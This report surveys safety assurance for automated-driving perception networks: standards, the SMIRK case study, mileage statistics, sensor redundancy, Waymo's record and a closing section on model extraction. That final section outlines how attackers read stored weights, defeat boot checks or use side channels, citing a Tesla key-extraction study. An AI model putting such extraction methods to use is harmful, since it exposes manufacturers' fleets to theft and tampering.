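ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means freedom from unreasonable risk caused by a system's limitations when nothing has broken. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes its process as a loop. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an unusual trailer, that could make a working system behave dangerously. If the risk is too high, they change the system. They then test the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones, adding any they find to the known list. Finally, the manufacturer must argue that the car will seldom meet the hazardous scenarios that remain unknown. The process includes foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attack.

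ISO/PAS 8800 applies both standards to machine learning. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the sources from which engineers should derive safety requirements for the AI, including the safety requirements already assigned to it, a definition of the inputs it may receive, and weaknesses found in operation. Engineers shift much of their attention from the program code to the data and the development tools.

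*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, but nobody has done this for Level 3 systems. To turn an acceptable rate of serious crashes into a permitted share of missed lorries, for example, an engineer would need to know how often cars meet stationary lorries, how long a typical miss lasts and how often another sensor makes up for it.

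### Building the argument with AMLAS

The standards leave the manufacturer to decide what evidence to collect and to explain why it is enough. AMLAS, a free method from the University of York, fills in much of that detail. It has six stages, each with a template for part of the argument. Borg and colleagues count 34 documents and other items that a developer produces when following it.

Safety engineers first analyse the whole car. One hazard is a collision with a stationary vehicle at motorway speed, and the corresponding system safety requirement is that the car must stop in time. In stage 1 they assign part of this requirement to the network, taking account of the car's other components. If lidar can detect the stationary vehicle independently, they may require less of the camera network. The network's requirement is still written in ordinary language, for instance that it must report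 any stationary vehicle in the lane from 100 metres away.

Stage 2 turns this sentence into requirements that a test can measure. Performance requirements might set the share of vehicles the network must detect and how far off its distance estimates may be. Robustness requirements list the conditions in which the network must still perform, such as rain, low sun or a dirty lens. In one example from the guidance, the box drawn around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. Hawkins and colleagues warn against generic accuracy scores because some errors are more dangerous than others. For example, misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is worse than misreading it as 30 mph.

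In stage 3 the developers specify and collect data, which must be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For the lorry, that means images taken from the height of the car's camera, showing many kinds of trailer in all the required conditions, with enough examples of each and correctly drawn boxes. The number of pictures needed for completeness grows quickly with the number of conditions. Hawkins and colleagues consider a system that reads 43 types of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction. Covering every combination just once would take 16,856 pictures.

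The developers divide the data into three sets. In stage 4, they train the network on development data and compare candidate networks on internal test data. Throughout, they keep a log of their decisions, such as where they set the detection threshold. In stage 5, people who did not develop the network test it on verification data that the developers have never seen. If the developers had seen this data, they could correct the network's errors on particular images without fixing the underlying weakness.

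Verification can also include mathematical proof. Existing tools can prove, for example, that a network's answer for one image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Hawkins and colleagues point out that such a proof reveals little about how the network performs in rain.

In stage 6, engineers put the network into the car and test the complete system in realistic scenarios. They monitor the assumptions behind the safety argument, such as a minimum level of daylight. They also plan for the errors they expect the network to make. For example, if it misses a pedestrian for a few frames, tracking can fill the gap.

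### Drawing the argument

Safety engineers usually draw such an argument in goal structuring notation (GSN). Rectangles contain claims, known as goals. Parallelograms contain strategies, which explain how smaller claims support a larger one, and circles contain the evidence, known as solutions. Round-cornered boxes give the context, ovals state assumptions or justifications, and a diamond marks a part that still needs work. A fragment for the lorry, written as a list, might look like this:

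- Goal: the network detects stationary vehicles early enough for the car to stop from 95 km/h.
  - Context: motorways in daylight, including rain.
  - Assumption: the car can brake at 6 m/s².
  - Strategy: argue separately about performance and robustness.
    - Goal: at 100 metres, the network detects the required share of stationary vehicles.
      - Solution: results on the verification data.
    - Goal: it also does so in rain and low sun.
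      - Still to be developed.

This fragment has a weakness, because its context includes rain and the car may not be able to brake at 6 m/s² on a wet road. In a long written report, the statements about rain and braking could be a hundred pages apart.

### SMIRK, a complete public example

Carmakers rarely publish their safety cases, but Borg and colleagues published the software, data and whole safety argument for SMIRK, a research system from Sweden. SMIRK brakes for pedestrians on rural roads and exists only in a simulator. It is a Level 1 system, so a driver remains in charge. Its ODD is very small: a straightforward asphalt road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

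When the simulated radar reports an object with a time to collision below four seconds, a network of about 7.5 million weights searches the camera image for pedestrians. If it detects one, a second network, an autoencoder, checks whether the part of the image around the detection resembles the training data. The autoencoder compresses that part into far fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs images similar to the training data well and others badly, so the software rejects any detection whose reconstruction error exceeds a set threshold. The car brakes fully if the detection passes this check and a few plausibility rules.

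The team identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking for something harmless ("ghost braking"). It judged that the driver could easily control the consequences of a miss by braking. At Level 3 the driver may be reading, so a manufacturer could not make that judgement and would need a much stricter limit on misses.

The data came from eight human figures in the simulator's catalogue, each walking or running through 616 scenarios that varied in speed, direction and distance. Simple shapes such as cones and cubes were the objects the car should not brake for. The developers trained the network on three adults and a cylinder. Engineers from another company then verified it on a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, cubes and pyramids. The table gives the main results from this verification.

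| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With the check for unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

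The system also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres and process at least ten images a second, and it met both requirements comfortably. In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, it braked every time and avoided 23 collisions. In the other two encounters, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. The system never braked for the shapes.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements, but this is doubtful for the one in the last row of the table. The written requirement allows at most 1% of five-frame sequences to contain more than one miss. The tests applied a limit of 3%, and the complete system's result was 2.3%, which is within the test limit but above the written one.

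The limits have a weak basis. The team took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance, adapted other figures from earlier research, and then confirmed that SMIRK could meet them. Nobody derived the limits from an acceptable number of injuries, so SMIRK has the same gap that *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* found in ISO/PAS 8800.

### What the average hides

Without the check for unfamiliar images, SMIRK's network produced too many false detections. The check removed 307 of them within 80 metres, but it also rejected 2,762 correct detections of pedestrians, about nine for every false one it removed. The construction worker accounted for 2,546 of these correct detections, presumably because his clothes looked different from those of the three adults in the training data.

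All the additional misses occurred within 50 metres. Each figure appeared in about a third of the close-range images, so the published counts imply that the complete system missed the construction worker in roughly 9% of the close-range images showing him. That is above the 7% limit, although the average miss rate for all pedestrians was 3.2%. Borg and colleagues looked closely at the child, whom they considered the most difficult case, and found a miss rate of 0.81%. The system tests did not reveal the problem either, because the car braked in all four scenarios with the worker.

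Detection was even worse for pedestrians entering or leaving the camera's view. The network alone missed 16% of them, and with the check it missed 22%. Only 1,031 of more than 200,000 images were of this kind, so they barely affected the average. But a car may have to brake hard for someone who steps into view from the roadside.

Once SMIRK has rejected an object because its image is unfamiliar, it continues to ignore that object, so one bad frame can prevent the car from braking for a person at all. This policy suits a system whose driver can still brake, but a Level 3 car would need to treat an unfamiliar object ahead as a reason to slow down.

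Whether a network's misses are isolated or consecutive matters as much as how many there are. Suppose two networks have the same average accuracy, each detecting stationary lorries in 99% of frames. The first misses each lorry in an occasional frame, and the tracking software bridges the gaps. The second detects 99 out of 100 lorries in every frame but misses the last, a dark car transporter, in every frame until the car hits it.

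Hawkins and colleagues suggest combining several frames when a network cannot reach the required accuracy on each one. Their example requires 80% accuracy and uses the majority result across frames. If errors were independent, a network that was right in 70% of frames could meet that requirement with five frames, because the majority would be right 84% of the time. But if the network fails because of a pedestrian's coat, it will probably fail in all five. SMIRK's requirement for five-frame sequences is therefore more informative than its average, though five frames cover only half a second of video.

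A manufacturer can make an average more useful by reporting results separately for each type of object, distance and condition, and by counting whole encounters as well as frames. The SMIRK team did some of this, and published enough detail for outsiders to find the construction worker. But a manufacturer can report separate results only for groups that someone has thought of and photographed.

### Do the test data represent the road?

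SMIRK's data cannot represent a real road, and its developers warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. Apart from the clouds, the simulated scenes contained only what someone had added. Real roads have things that look vaguely human, such as statues, posters, reflections and bushes, and the network never had to reject any of them. All the simulated pedestrians also had the same radar signature.

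A data set can pass a check for balance and still have a gap. The team compared the mix of figures with Swedish accident statistics and found that children made up 12.5% of the data and 12% of pedestrian deaths. That comparison covered all three data sets together, and the only child was in the verification data, so the network trained on no children. This was a demanding test of whether the network could generalise, and at short range it did. But the match with the accident statistics did not show that the training data was balanced.

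Real images solve some of these problems, but the aim of finding failures conflicts with the aim of estimating the error rate on the road. AMLAS recommends filling the verification data with difficult cases to find failures, so the error rate on that data is not an estimate of the error rate on the road. Images sampled at random from ordinary driving do give such an estimate, but they may contain hardly any stationary lorries at night. A manufacturer needs both collections and should not quote a result from one as if it came from the other.

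*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) tries to make "representative" more precise for one part of the problem, the condition of the camera. It proposes attaching an explicit set of conditions to each performance requirement, instead of demanding robustness in general. It sorts sources of degradation, such as scratches, ageing and a distorting windscreen, into five groups and lists the possible combinations within each. Removing the combinations that make no sense leaves 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations in the five groups.

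That makes 252 situations, which a manufacturer could test. But a car can have an old lens, a scratch and poor light at the same time. Combining the five groups freely would produce about 81 million situations, even without varying the weather, the road or the lorry. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave choosing the most critical combinations to future work. For now, a manufacturer has to justify the combinations its safety case leaves out, and relies mostly on expert judgement to do so.

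### Requirements that fall behind the network

Engineers also have to update the safety argument as the product changes. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers who work on automotive perception, mostly in Sweden. They found that new networks, sensors and functions often arrive faster than engineers can update the written requirements and repeat the tests.

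A new camera changes the resolution, range or field of view on which earlier requirements depended. One interviewee said that new software can make the same hardware behave differently. Another, an engineering manager, said that individual countries now adapt tests that used to come only from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme. Manufacturers therefore have to maintain several versions of their requirements. When a system begins to predict pedestrians' movements as well as detect them, engineers may rely on the predictions before anyone has specified how accurate they must be.

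The sixteen interviews suggest a practical weakness in any safety case for a network that receives updates. The requirements, test results and weights may each belong to a different version, and the document an assessor reads may describe a network that the car no longer runs. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these gaps are, and the study did not measure whether they made any car less safe.

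### Bounding the network's error

Some researchers try to make the car safe despite the network's errors, for example by adding a runtime monitor, a simpler piece of software that watches the network. *Taming Silent Failures* proposes a monitor with a formal specification, so that engineers can argue in the safety case that it will detect a failure and bring the car to a safe state. They can specify the monitor's task much more fully than the task of recognising a pedestrian. But the monitor must still detect the failure, and experience with SMIRK shows that a check can introduce errors of its own.

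A perception contract takes a more mathematical approach. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it with the help of a set *R* of safe states, for instance all the combinations of speed and distance from which a car can still stop. For each true state *x*, the contract *M*(*x*) gives the range of outputs that the network might produce. It has to satisfy two conditions:

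- Conformance: in every environment that the contract covers, the network's actual output lies within *M*(*x*).
- Correctness: whichever output in *M*(*x*) the controller receives, its response keeps the car in *R*.

If both conditions hold, a car that starts in a safe state never leaves the safe set. For example, suppose a network's distance estimates are always within 10% of the truth and a car at 95 km/h needs 66 metres to stop. If the controller brakes as soon as the estimate falls to 73 metres, the car will stop in time even if the estimate is 10% too high.

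While driving, the car has only the network's output, not the true state. Miao and colleagues therefore estimate all the true states that could have produced that output and have the controller respond to the riskiest of them. They tested this on simulated cruise control in various weather conditions. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of the 45 scenarios in which the original system had become unsafe. It lengthened the corrected journeys by only 2.8% on average, so the improvement did not come simply from driving very slowly.

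Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining unsafe scenarios to network outputs that fell outside the estimated range. The guarantee is weak here because engineers can prove correctness from equations for the car and its controller, but can only use data to check whether the network's outputs stay within the range. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a statistical method to set a range that holds with a chosen probability, then calculates every state the car could reach within a given time. That probability is normally valid only if new images resemble those used to set the range. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) adapts the controller when inputs are unfamiliar, because the network's true error is then unknown.

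Contracts also work better for wrong measurements than for complete misses. If the network may fail to report a lorry at all, the contract has to allow the output "no vehicle ahead" when a lorry is there. The controller would then have to be safe without any report of the lorry, which is impossible at 95 km/h unless another sensor detects it. The engineer therefore still needs evidence that dangerous misses will hardly ever happen.

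### Safety cases for end-to-end driving models

A contract can only bound a quantity that the network outputs, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. An end-to-end model may never output such a quantity. The newest variants are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take in camera images and written or spoken language and produce driving actions. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) examines a hazard that these models add, which is that a passenger may tell the car to overtake or reverse when doing so is dangerous.

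Yu and colleagues provide two reusable patterns in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), one for arguing that the system rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts suitable ones. The second is necessary because a car that refused every instruction would be of little use. Both patterns divide the claim by driving situation, such as crossing an intersection, changing lanes or making a U-turn. Yu and colleagues applied the patterns to SimLingo, a research model that drives in a simulator using only a camera.

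The patterns organise the argument about instructions well but help much less with perception. The hazard analysis behind SimLingo's safety case treats perception as a single function, processing camera information properly, which is even less specific than "recognise a pedestrian". To support a claim that the model performs this function, a manufacturer would have to either test the model's driving in each situation, or train it to also output objects and distances and then show that its driving decisions depend on those outputs.

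The procedure for completing the case also makes it easy to overlook reasons for doubt, because the analyst searches the system's documentation only for evidence that supports each of the most detailed claims. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) uses a method called Assurance 2.0, which makes such doubts, or "defeaters", part of the argument. For the claim about stationary vehicles, a defeater might be that the verification images include no car transporters with their ramps down. The engineers would then have to add such images, explain why they are unnecessary or withdraw the claim.

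## How much can testing prove?

The most direct evidence that a network hardly ever misses anything dangerous would be a long record of driving without a serious crash. But serious crashes are so rare, even among human drivers, that no manufacturer can build a long enough record before a car goes on sale. So manufacturers have to supplement road tests with staged scenarios, simulation, monitoring after sale, and an argument that the car's sensors will seldom fail together.

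### The distance needed

Suppose a system fails at an average rate of λ failures per mile, and every mile carries the same small risk whatever happened before. The chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is then (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is almost exactly exp(−λ*n*). To claim with confidence *C* that the true rate is below λ, the manufacturer must drive so far that a system with the rate λ would have only a 1 − *C* chance of a clean record. Setting exp(−λ*n*) equal to 1 − *C* and solving for *n* gives

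*n* = −ln(1 − *C*)/λ.

At 95% confidence the numerator is about 3, so the car must cover three times the average distance between failures.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this to American traffic. Human driving there resulted in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one every 92 million miles. To show that it was no worse than human drivers, an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. By the same method, a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

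Demonstrating a system's safety takes the least test driving if the system has no failures. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed to estimate the failure rate to within 20%, and the distance needed for an 80% chance of showing that a system is better than human drivers when it is 20% better.

| What the test should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
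|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than humans', with no failures seen | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than humans', if truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Road tests can therefore support a modest claim about injuries, but not one about deaths. Claims about deaths are even harder to test for a Level 3 system used on motorways, which are safer than other roads. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) reports 1.1 deaths per billion kilometres on German motorways in 2019, against 4.0 on all German roads. Showing that a system matches the motorway figure would take about 2.7 billion kilometres without a death. A fleet of 200 cars, the size reported for GM's test fleet, would need more than 15 years of continuous driving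 at 100 km/h to cover that distance. The UN and Chinese rules also compare the system with a careful driver, who is presumably safer than the average one, so the distance should be longer still.

Testing the network separately, on labelled images, does not avoid the problem. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that direct proof would take at least 1.5 trillion frames, even at one frame per ten metres driven. Labelling them by hand, at five minutes per frame, would cost about €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's annual output. Several factors in this estimate are guesses, including a requirement that the car be ten times safer than a human. Automatic labelling would be far cheaper, but the manufacturer would then need evidence that the software's labels were correct.

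### What happens to the miles after an update?

The calculation also requires λ to stay constant throughout the test. Retraining the network changes its weights and may change the failure rate. Suppose the RAND fleet of 100 cars receives a new network every three months. Each version would cover about 5.5 million miles, and driving that distance without a death would support only a claim that the rate is below 55 deaths per 100 million miles, about 50 times the human rate.

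Miles driven with an old network still provide some evidence about its replacement if the manufacturer can show that the new network is at least as good. Engineers can run recorded camera and lidar data through both versions and examine every object that only one of them detects. This is a strong test for the recorded situations. But a network that corrects a hundred old misses may introduce ten new ones in situations nobody recorded, and a new camera may make the recordings unrepresentative. Waymo pools results from successive software releases in its published crash statistics because dividing the miles among them would leave too few for each. The pooled figure describes the service's history well but is only indirect evidence about the latest release.

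### Testing scenarios instead of miles

Most motorway driving is uneventful and reveals little about dangerous situations. In scenario-based testing, engineers divide the risk by situation. If situation *i* occurs *f*ᵢ times per kilometre and the car crashes in a fraction *p*ᵢ of cases, the overall crash rate is

λ = *f*₁*p*₁ + *f*₂*p*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*p*ₙ.

Suppose a car meets a stationary lorry in its lane once every 100,000 kilometres, and the manufacturer will accept one resulting crash per billion kilometres. The car can therefore fail in at most one encounter in 10,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 encounters without a failure. The car would have to drive 3 billion kilometres in ordinary traffic to meet that many lorries, but engineers can stage some of the encounters on a track and simulate the rest.

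To make these savings, the manufacturer has to know how often each situation occurs and whether the list is complete. A situation missing from the list adds nothing to the calculated risk, however dangerous it is.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes how BMW used a method of this kind for its Level 3 system. The paper calls trying to prove safety by road tests alone the "approval trap". BMW's engineers listed hazardous scenarios and used experiments, field data and expert judgement to estimate how uncertain each relevant quantity was. They then simulated many random combinations of traffic and sensor performance to estimate the remaining risk. A sensitivity analysis showed which uncertainties affected that estimate most, and so where more data would help. The published examples use simplified numbers, so outsiders can assess the method but not BMW's result.

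### When is a simulator credible?

Thirty thousand successful simulated encounters show that the car rarely fails in the simulator. If spray from other vehicles hides the lorry in one real encounter out of 1,000 and the simulator has no spray, the real failure rate is at least ten times the limit in the example. Running another million simulations would not reveal the problem.

The manufacturer can test the simulator's credibility by recreating real track tests in it. Engineers might drive towards a parked lorry a hundred times in different light, simulate the same hundred runs, and compare the distance at which the network first detects the lorry. The average distances should be similar, and the network should also fail in the same runs, because a simulator that reproduces the easy cases and gets the hard ones wrong could still match the real average. Each condition needs its own comparison,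 since agreement in daylight gives little reason to trust simulated rain.

The realism a simulator needs also depends on its purpose. If its scenes convince a human, the GM simulator that St. John and Householder describe can provide evidence about how people respond to a takeover request. But those scenes may still lack the sensor noise or reflections that confuse a perception network.

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results suggest that the software would prevent many crashes that people cause. But reconstructing human crashes is a poor way to test for mistakes that people seldom make.

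### Monitoring cars in service

Customers' cars soon cover far more distance than a test fleet. If 100,000 owners each used a Level 3 system for 5,000 kilometres a year, they would reach 2.7 billion kilometres in about five and a half years. The manufacturer would probably have replaced the network several times by then, and the public would have borne the risk in the meantime. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies as an intermediate step, and regulations designed to change as evidence comes in.

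Monitoring is more useful for events that happen more often than crashes, such as emergency braking, late detections or disagreements between sensors. If lidar detects an object that the camera network missed, the car can save the data for engineers to examine. If both miss it, there is no disagreement to record, but usually one of them detects the object as the car gets closer, and engineers can then work backwards to find when the sensors should have detected it. This takes a deliberate programme of data collection, which helps explain why BMW counted monitoring among its high costs.

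Outsiders have less data, because the crash reports that NHTSA requires don't have to state how far a company's automated vehicles drive. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, explains that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate their crash rates. The institute considers the federal data inadequate for continuously monitoring a large expansion.

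### Can a second sensor reduce the testing?

Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss one object in 10,000, and the car brakes if either detects the object. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same object once in 100 million encounters (10,000 × 10,000). *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) uses this argument to support building two sensing subsystems that could each drive the car alone.

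Using independent subsystems could greatly reduce the testing needed. Gottschalk and colleagues consider a target of one fatal perception failure per 5 billion kilometres. Testing the whole system against that target would take about 15 billion kilometres. With two independent subsystems, testing each separately would take roughly 520,000 kilometres in total, a reduction by a factor of nearly 29,000.

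Now suppose that 1% of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both, such as heavy spray. If *p* is the chance that one channel misses an object and β the share of misses with a common cause, the chance that both miss it is about

β*p* + (1 − β)²*p*².

With *p* at one in 10,000 and β at 1%, the first term is one in a million and the second about one in 100 million. The shared cause makes a double miss roughly a hundred times as likely as it would be if the sensors failed independently, and improving either sensor's independent performance would barely reduce that risk.

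The manufacturer could test whether the camera and lidar fail independently. To show with 95% confidence that the lidar also misses fewer than 1% of the objects the camera misses, engineers need about 300 camera misses in which the lidar detected the object every time. If the camera misses one object in 10,000, that takes 3 million encounters. To support a combined miss rate of one in 100 million, they would need 30,000 such camera misses, and therefore 300 million encounters, as many as if they had tested the two channels together. Redundancy reduces the testing needed only to the extent that engineers have other reasons to believe the failures are independent.

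The BMW paper works through a similar example with three sensors, in which the car brakes if at least two detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor never misses the pedestrian, one misses once and one misses twice. To allow for the small sample, the method adds one to each number of misses and two to the number of encounters, giving miss rates of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If failures are independent, at least two sensors miss the pedestrian in about 11 of every million encounters. Testing that figure directly would take around 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as many encounters. But if something blinded two sensors at once in one encounter out of 10,000, the true failure rate would be about ten times the estimate, and there is a 90% chance that it would not happen in the 1,000 encounters tested.

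### Are camera, radar and lidar errors independent?

Different kinds of sensor fail for different reasons. Direct sun can blind a camera while radar continues to measure distances correctly. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) considers it reasonable to assume that sensors fail independently in isolated conditions of this sort, but not when some faults occur in the system they share. A software delay can corrupt the data before fusion. A calibration fault can place objects in the wrong position while every sensor appears to be working.

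Different networks can also make the same mistakes. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks on small images of characters and everyday objects, and varied their training data, design and starting weights. Even in the most diverse pairs, the networks' errors had a correlation of nearly 0.6, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the networks always fail together. If two channels that each miss one object in 10,000 had that correlation, both would miss the same object about once in 17,000 encounters, so the second channel would add very little protection.

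Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, to imitate different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, but not enough to achieve the reduction in test data that independence would allow. These were toy tasks, and a real camera and lidar differ much more than two views of a digit, so the figure of 0.6 should not be applied to a car. The experiments do show that training networks separately is a poor reason to assume their errors are independent.

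*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) argues that engineers should judge redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers, not by the number of sensors. A single forward-facing lidar may back up the camera in detecting a lorry ahead, but not a motorcycle approaching from behind. Carmakers do not normally publish how often their cameras, radar and lidar miss the same object, so outsiders cannot tell how close a production car's sensors come to failing independently. Until they do, the most defensible approach is to include an explicit allowance for failures with a shared cause in the safety case and explain the evidence for its size.

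### Defining and detecting corner cases

Some shared causes are objects or conditions that none of the car's networks has learned to handle. Engineers call rare, difficult situations like these corner cases. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of strange object, and a car meets each kind once per billion kilometres on average. After RAND's 275 million miles (443 million kilometres), a fleet would have met about 440 strange objects, but about 640 of the 1,000 kinds would never have appeared.

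Earlier definitions of corner cases relied on examples, sorted into groups such as damaged pixels, unfamiliar weather, unknown objects and dangerous manoeuvres. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) point out in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* that one such scheme treats a traffic jam as an anomaly. Traffic jams have been the main setting for Level 3 systems so far.

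Schmidt and colleagues instead define a corner case by the network's training data. An image *x* with the correct label *y* is a corner case if their joint probability, *P*(*x*, *y*), is close to zero under the distribution of that data. In a semantic corner case, an otherwise familiar scene contains something new, such as an aeroplane on the road. In a co-variate corner case, the objects are familiar but the whole image looks different, as in fog. By this definition, the same foggy road can be a corner case for one maker's network and not for another's, and it stops being one once the developers add enough foggy images to the training data.

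Schmidt and colleagues propose one detector for unknown objects and another for fog and similar changes. In the first, the network assigns each pixel an amount of evidence κ for each of the *K* classes it was trained to recognize, and the uncertainty is *K* divided by the sum of the κ values. With three classes, κ values of 1, 1 and 1 give an uncertainty of 3/3, or 1, while values of 28, 1 and 1 give 3/30, or 0.1. A cluster of uncertain pixels suggests an unfamiliar object. The second detector compares the network's internal representation of the whole image with those of the training images, and raises an alarm if few of them are nearby. The team tested the approach on standard image collections and on a new set that adds fog to pictures of lost cargo, and reports strong performance.

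A detector that works well on single images may still be hard to use in a car. At 30 frames a second, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary frames would raise a false alarm about every three seconds. The software would have to combine evidence over time, which Schmidt and colleagues leave to future work. They also exclude dangers that no single image reveals, such as a child hidden behind a parked car. Flagging unusual images also doesn't reliably catch mistakes, because a network can recognise a strange trailer correctly and miss an ordinary one.

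### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

Waymo's Level 4 taxis provide by far the largest public record of driving without a human at the wheel, with 271.3 million miles through June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had about 180 crashes involving an injury, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It also calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

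The independent IIHS study supports the general finding. It found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. The result for all police-reportable crashes varied between cities, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

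Waymo has driven almost RAND's 275 million miles, but the company says this is too little to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths alone. RAND's distance applies only if there are no deaths and the aim is to match the human rate. Conclusions about injuries require far fewer miles, because injuries are much more common and the difference between Waymo and human drivers is large.

The comparison provides little evidence about motorways, because Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, where the company had driven only a limited distance. Waymo's cars also had 96% fewer injury-causing collisions than the benchmark at intersections, but only 48% fewer in which the front of one vehicle hit the rear of another. Front-to-rear collisions are an obvious risk in motorway queues, although Waymo's count includes those in which another driver hit its car.

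California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, effective 11 November 2026. According to Walford (2026), in *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving*, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, and another had tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 on 6 November. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the Route 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and paused freeway driving in its other markets.

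Waymo already knew about the problem. Six of its cars had passed ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April, and seven had entered lanes under construction near San Francisco on a single day in May. In its recall filing, which covered 3,871 driving systems, Waymo said the software had either failed to recognise the construction zones or given priority to avoiding other hazards. It paused freeway service, updated the software and resumed in late July. The November incidents happened after that update, so whatever tests Waymo ran on it did not cover everything the cars would meet.

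The good injury record is compatible with the ban because the record averages over many city miles, while the ban concerns a rare situation on roads that the benchmark leaves out. The incidents also show a weakness in counting miles, because failures in cars with the same software are not independent. If one car misreads a closure, others that arrive at the same place are likely to misread it too.

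A Level 3 manufacturer cannot avoid this difficulty by excluding roadworks from the ODD, because the system must still recognise the cones before it can issue a takeover request.

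## How can a network be taken out of a car on sale?

Every car the manufacturer sells contains a working copy of its tested perception network. Someone who wants the weights can try to read them from the car's storage, defeat the checks that the driving computer makes as it starts, infer them from the signals a chip gives off while the network runs, or get them from the manufacturer's servers. Security researchers call this model extraction, a term that also covers copying a network by observing its outputs. No one is publicly known to have extracted a complete perception network from a Level 3 car. In the best-documented study, researchers found that they could extract the key that decrypts the weights of the Level 2 system in Tesla's cars.

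### An attacker who owns the car

The attacker may be the car's owner, whom most car security is designed to protect. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026), a guide for engineers who assess such threats, distinguishes attackers by their access. Owners have unlimited time with their own car and can buy spare control units. A third party such as a thief has the victim's car for minutes or hours, and can rarely remove a control unit and put it back unnoticed. A remote attacker can reach only what is accessible through software.

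Anyone who buys a used driving computer has the same freedom as the car's owner and doesn't need the rest of the car. The Level 3 cars that Mercedes-Benz and BMW have already sold will change hands and eventually reach scrapyards, which can sell the computers as parts. A buyer who ruins one computer can try again with another. The manufacturer is unlikely to notice, because the computer doesn't have to be connected to the internet.

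The attacker also needs to succeed with only one car. Cars with the same hardware and software version normally carry the same weights, so one extraction exposes the network used across the fleet.

Taking out the network requires skill and patience more than money. According to the guide, equipment for physically disturbing a chip costs from tens to a few hundred US dollars. But Keysight (2024), a maker of test equipment, reports that the researchers who broke into Tesla's computer needed several months to get their method working.

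### Reading the stored files

The simplest way is to copy the computer's storage and find the file that holds the weights. This works if the manufacturer has encrypted neither the storage nor the file. Tesla's older Autopilot computers had unencrypted storage, but the newer ones encrypt it, according to *Glitching AP4*, the slides of a talk by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues.

In a lawsuit over a crash, Tesla claimed that it could not find data about the collision, so the plaintiffs' lawyers turned to a hacker known as greentheonly, who recovers data from damaged Teslas. According to the Washington Post account quoted in FlowingData's *hacker accesses crash data against tesla in 243m ruling* (2025), he worked on a laptop from a forensic copy of the Autopilot unit's contents and found key data within minutes, although it was marked for deletion. He also found confirmation that Tesla had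 received a snapshot of the collision moments after it happened.

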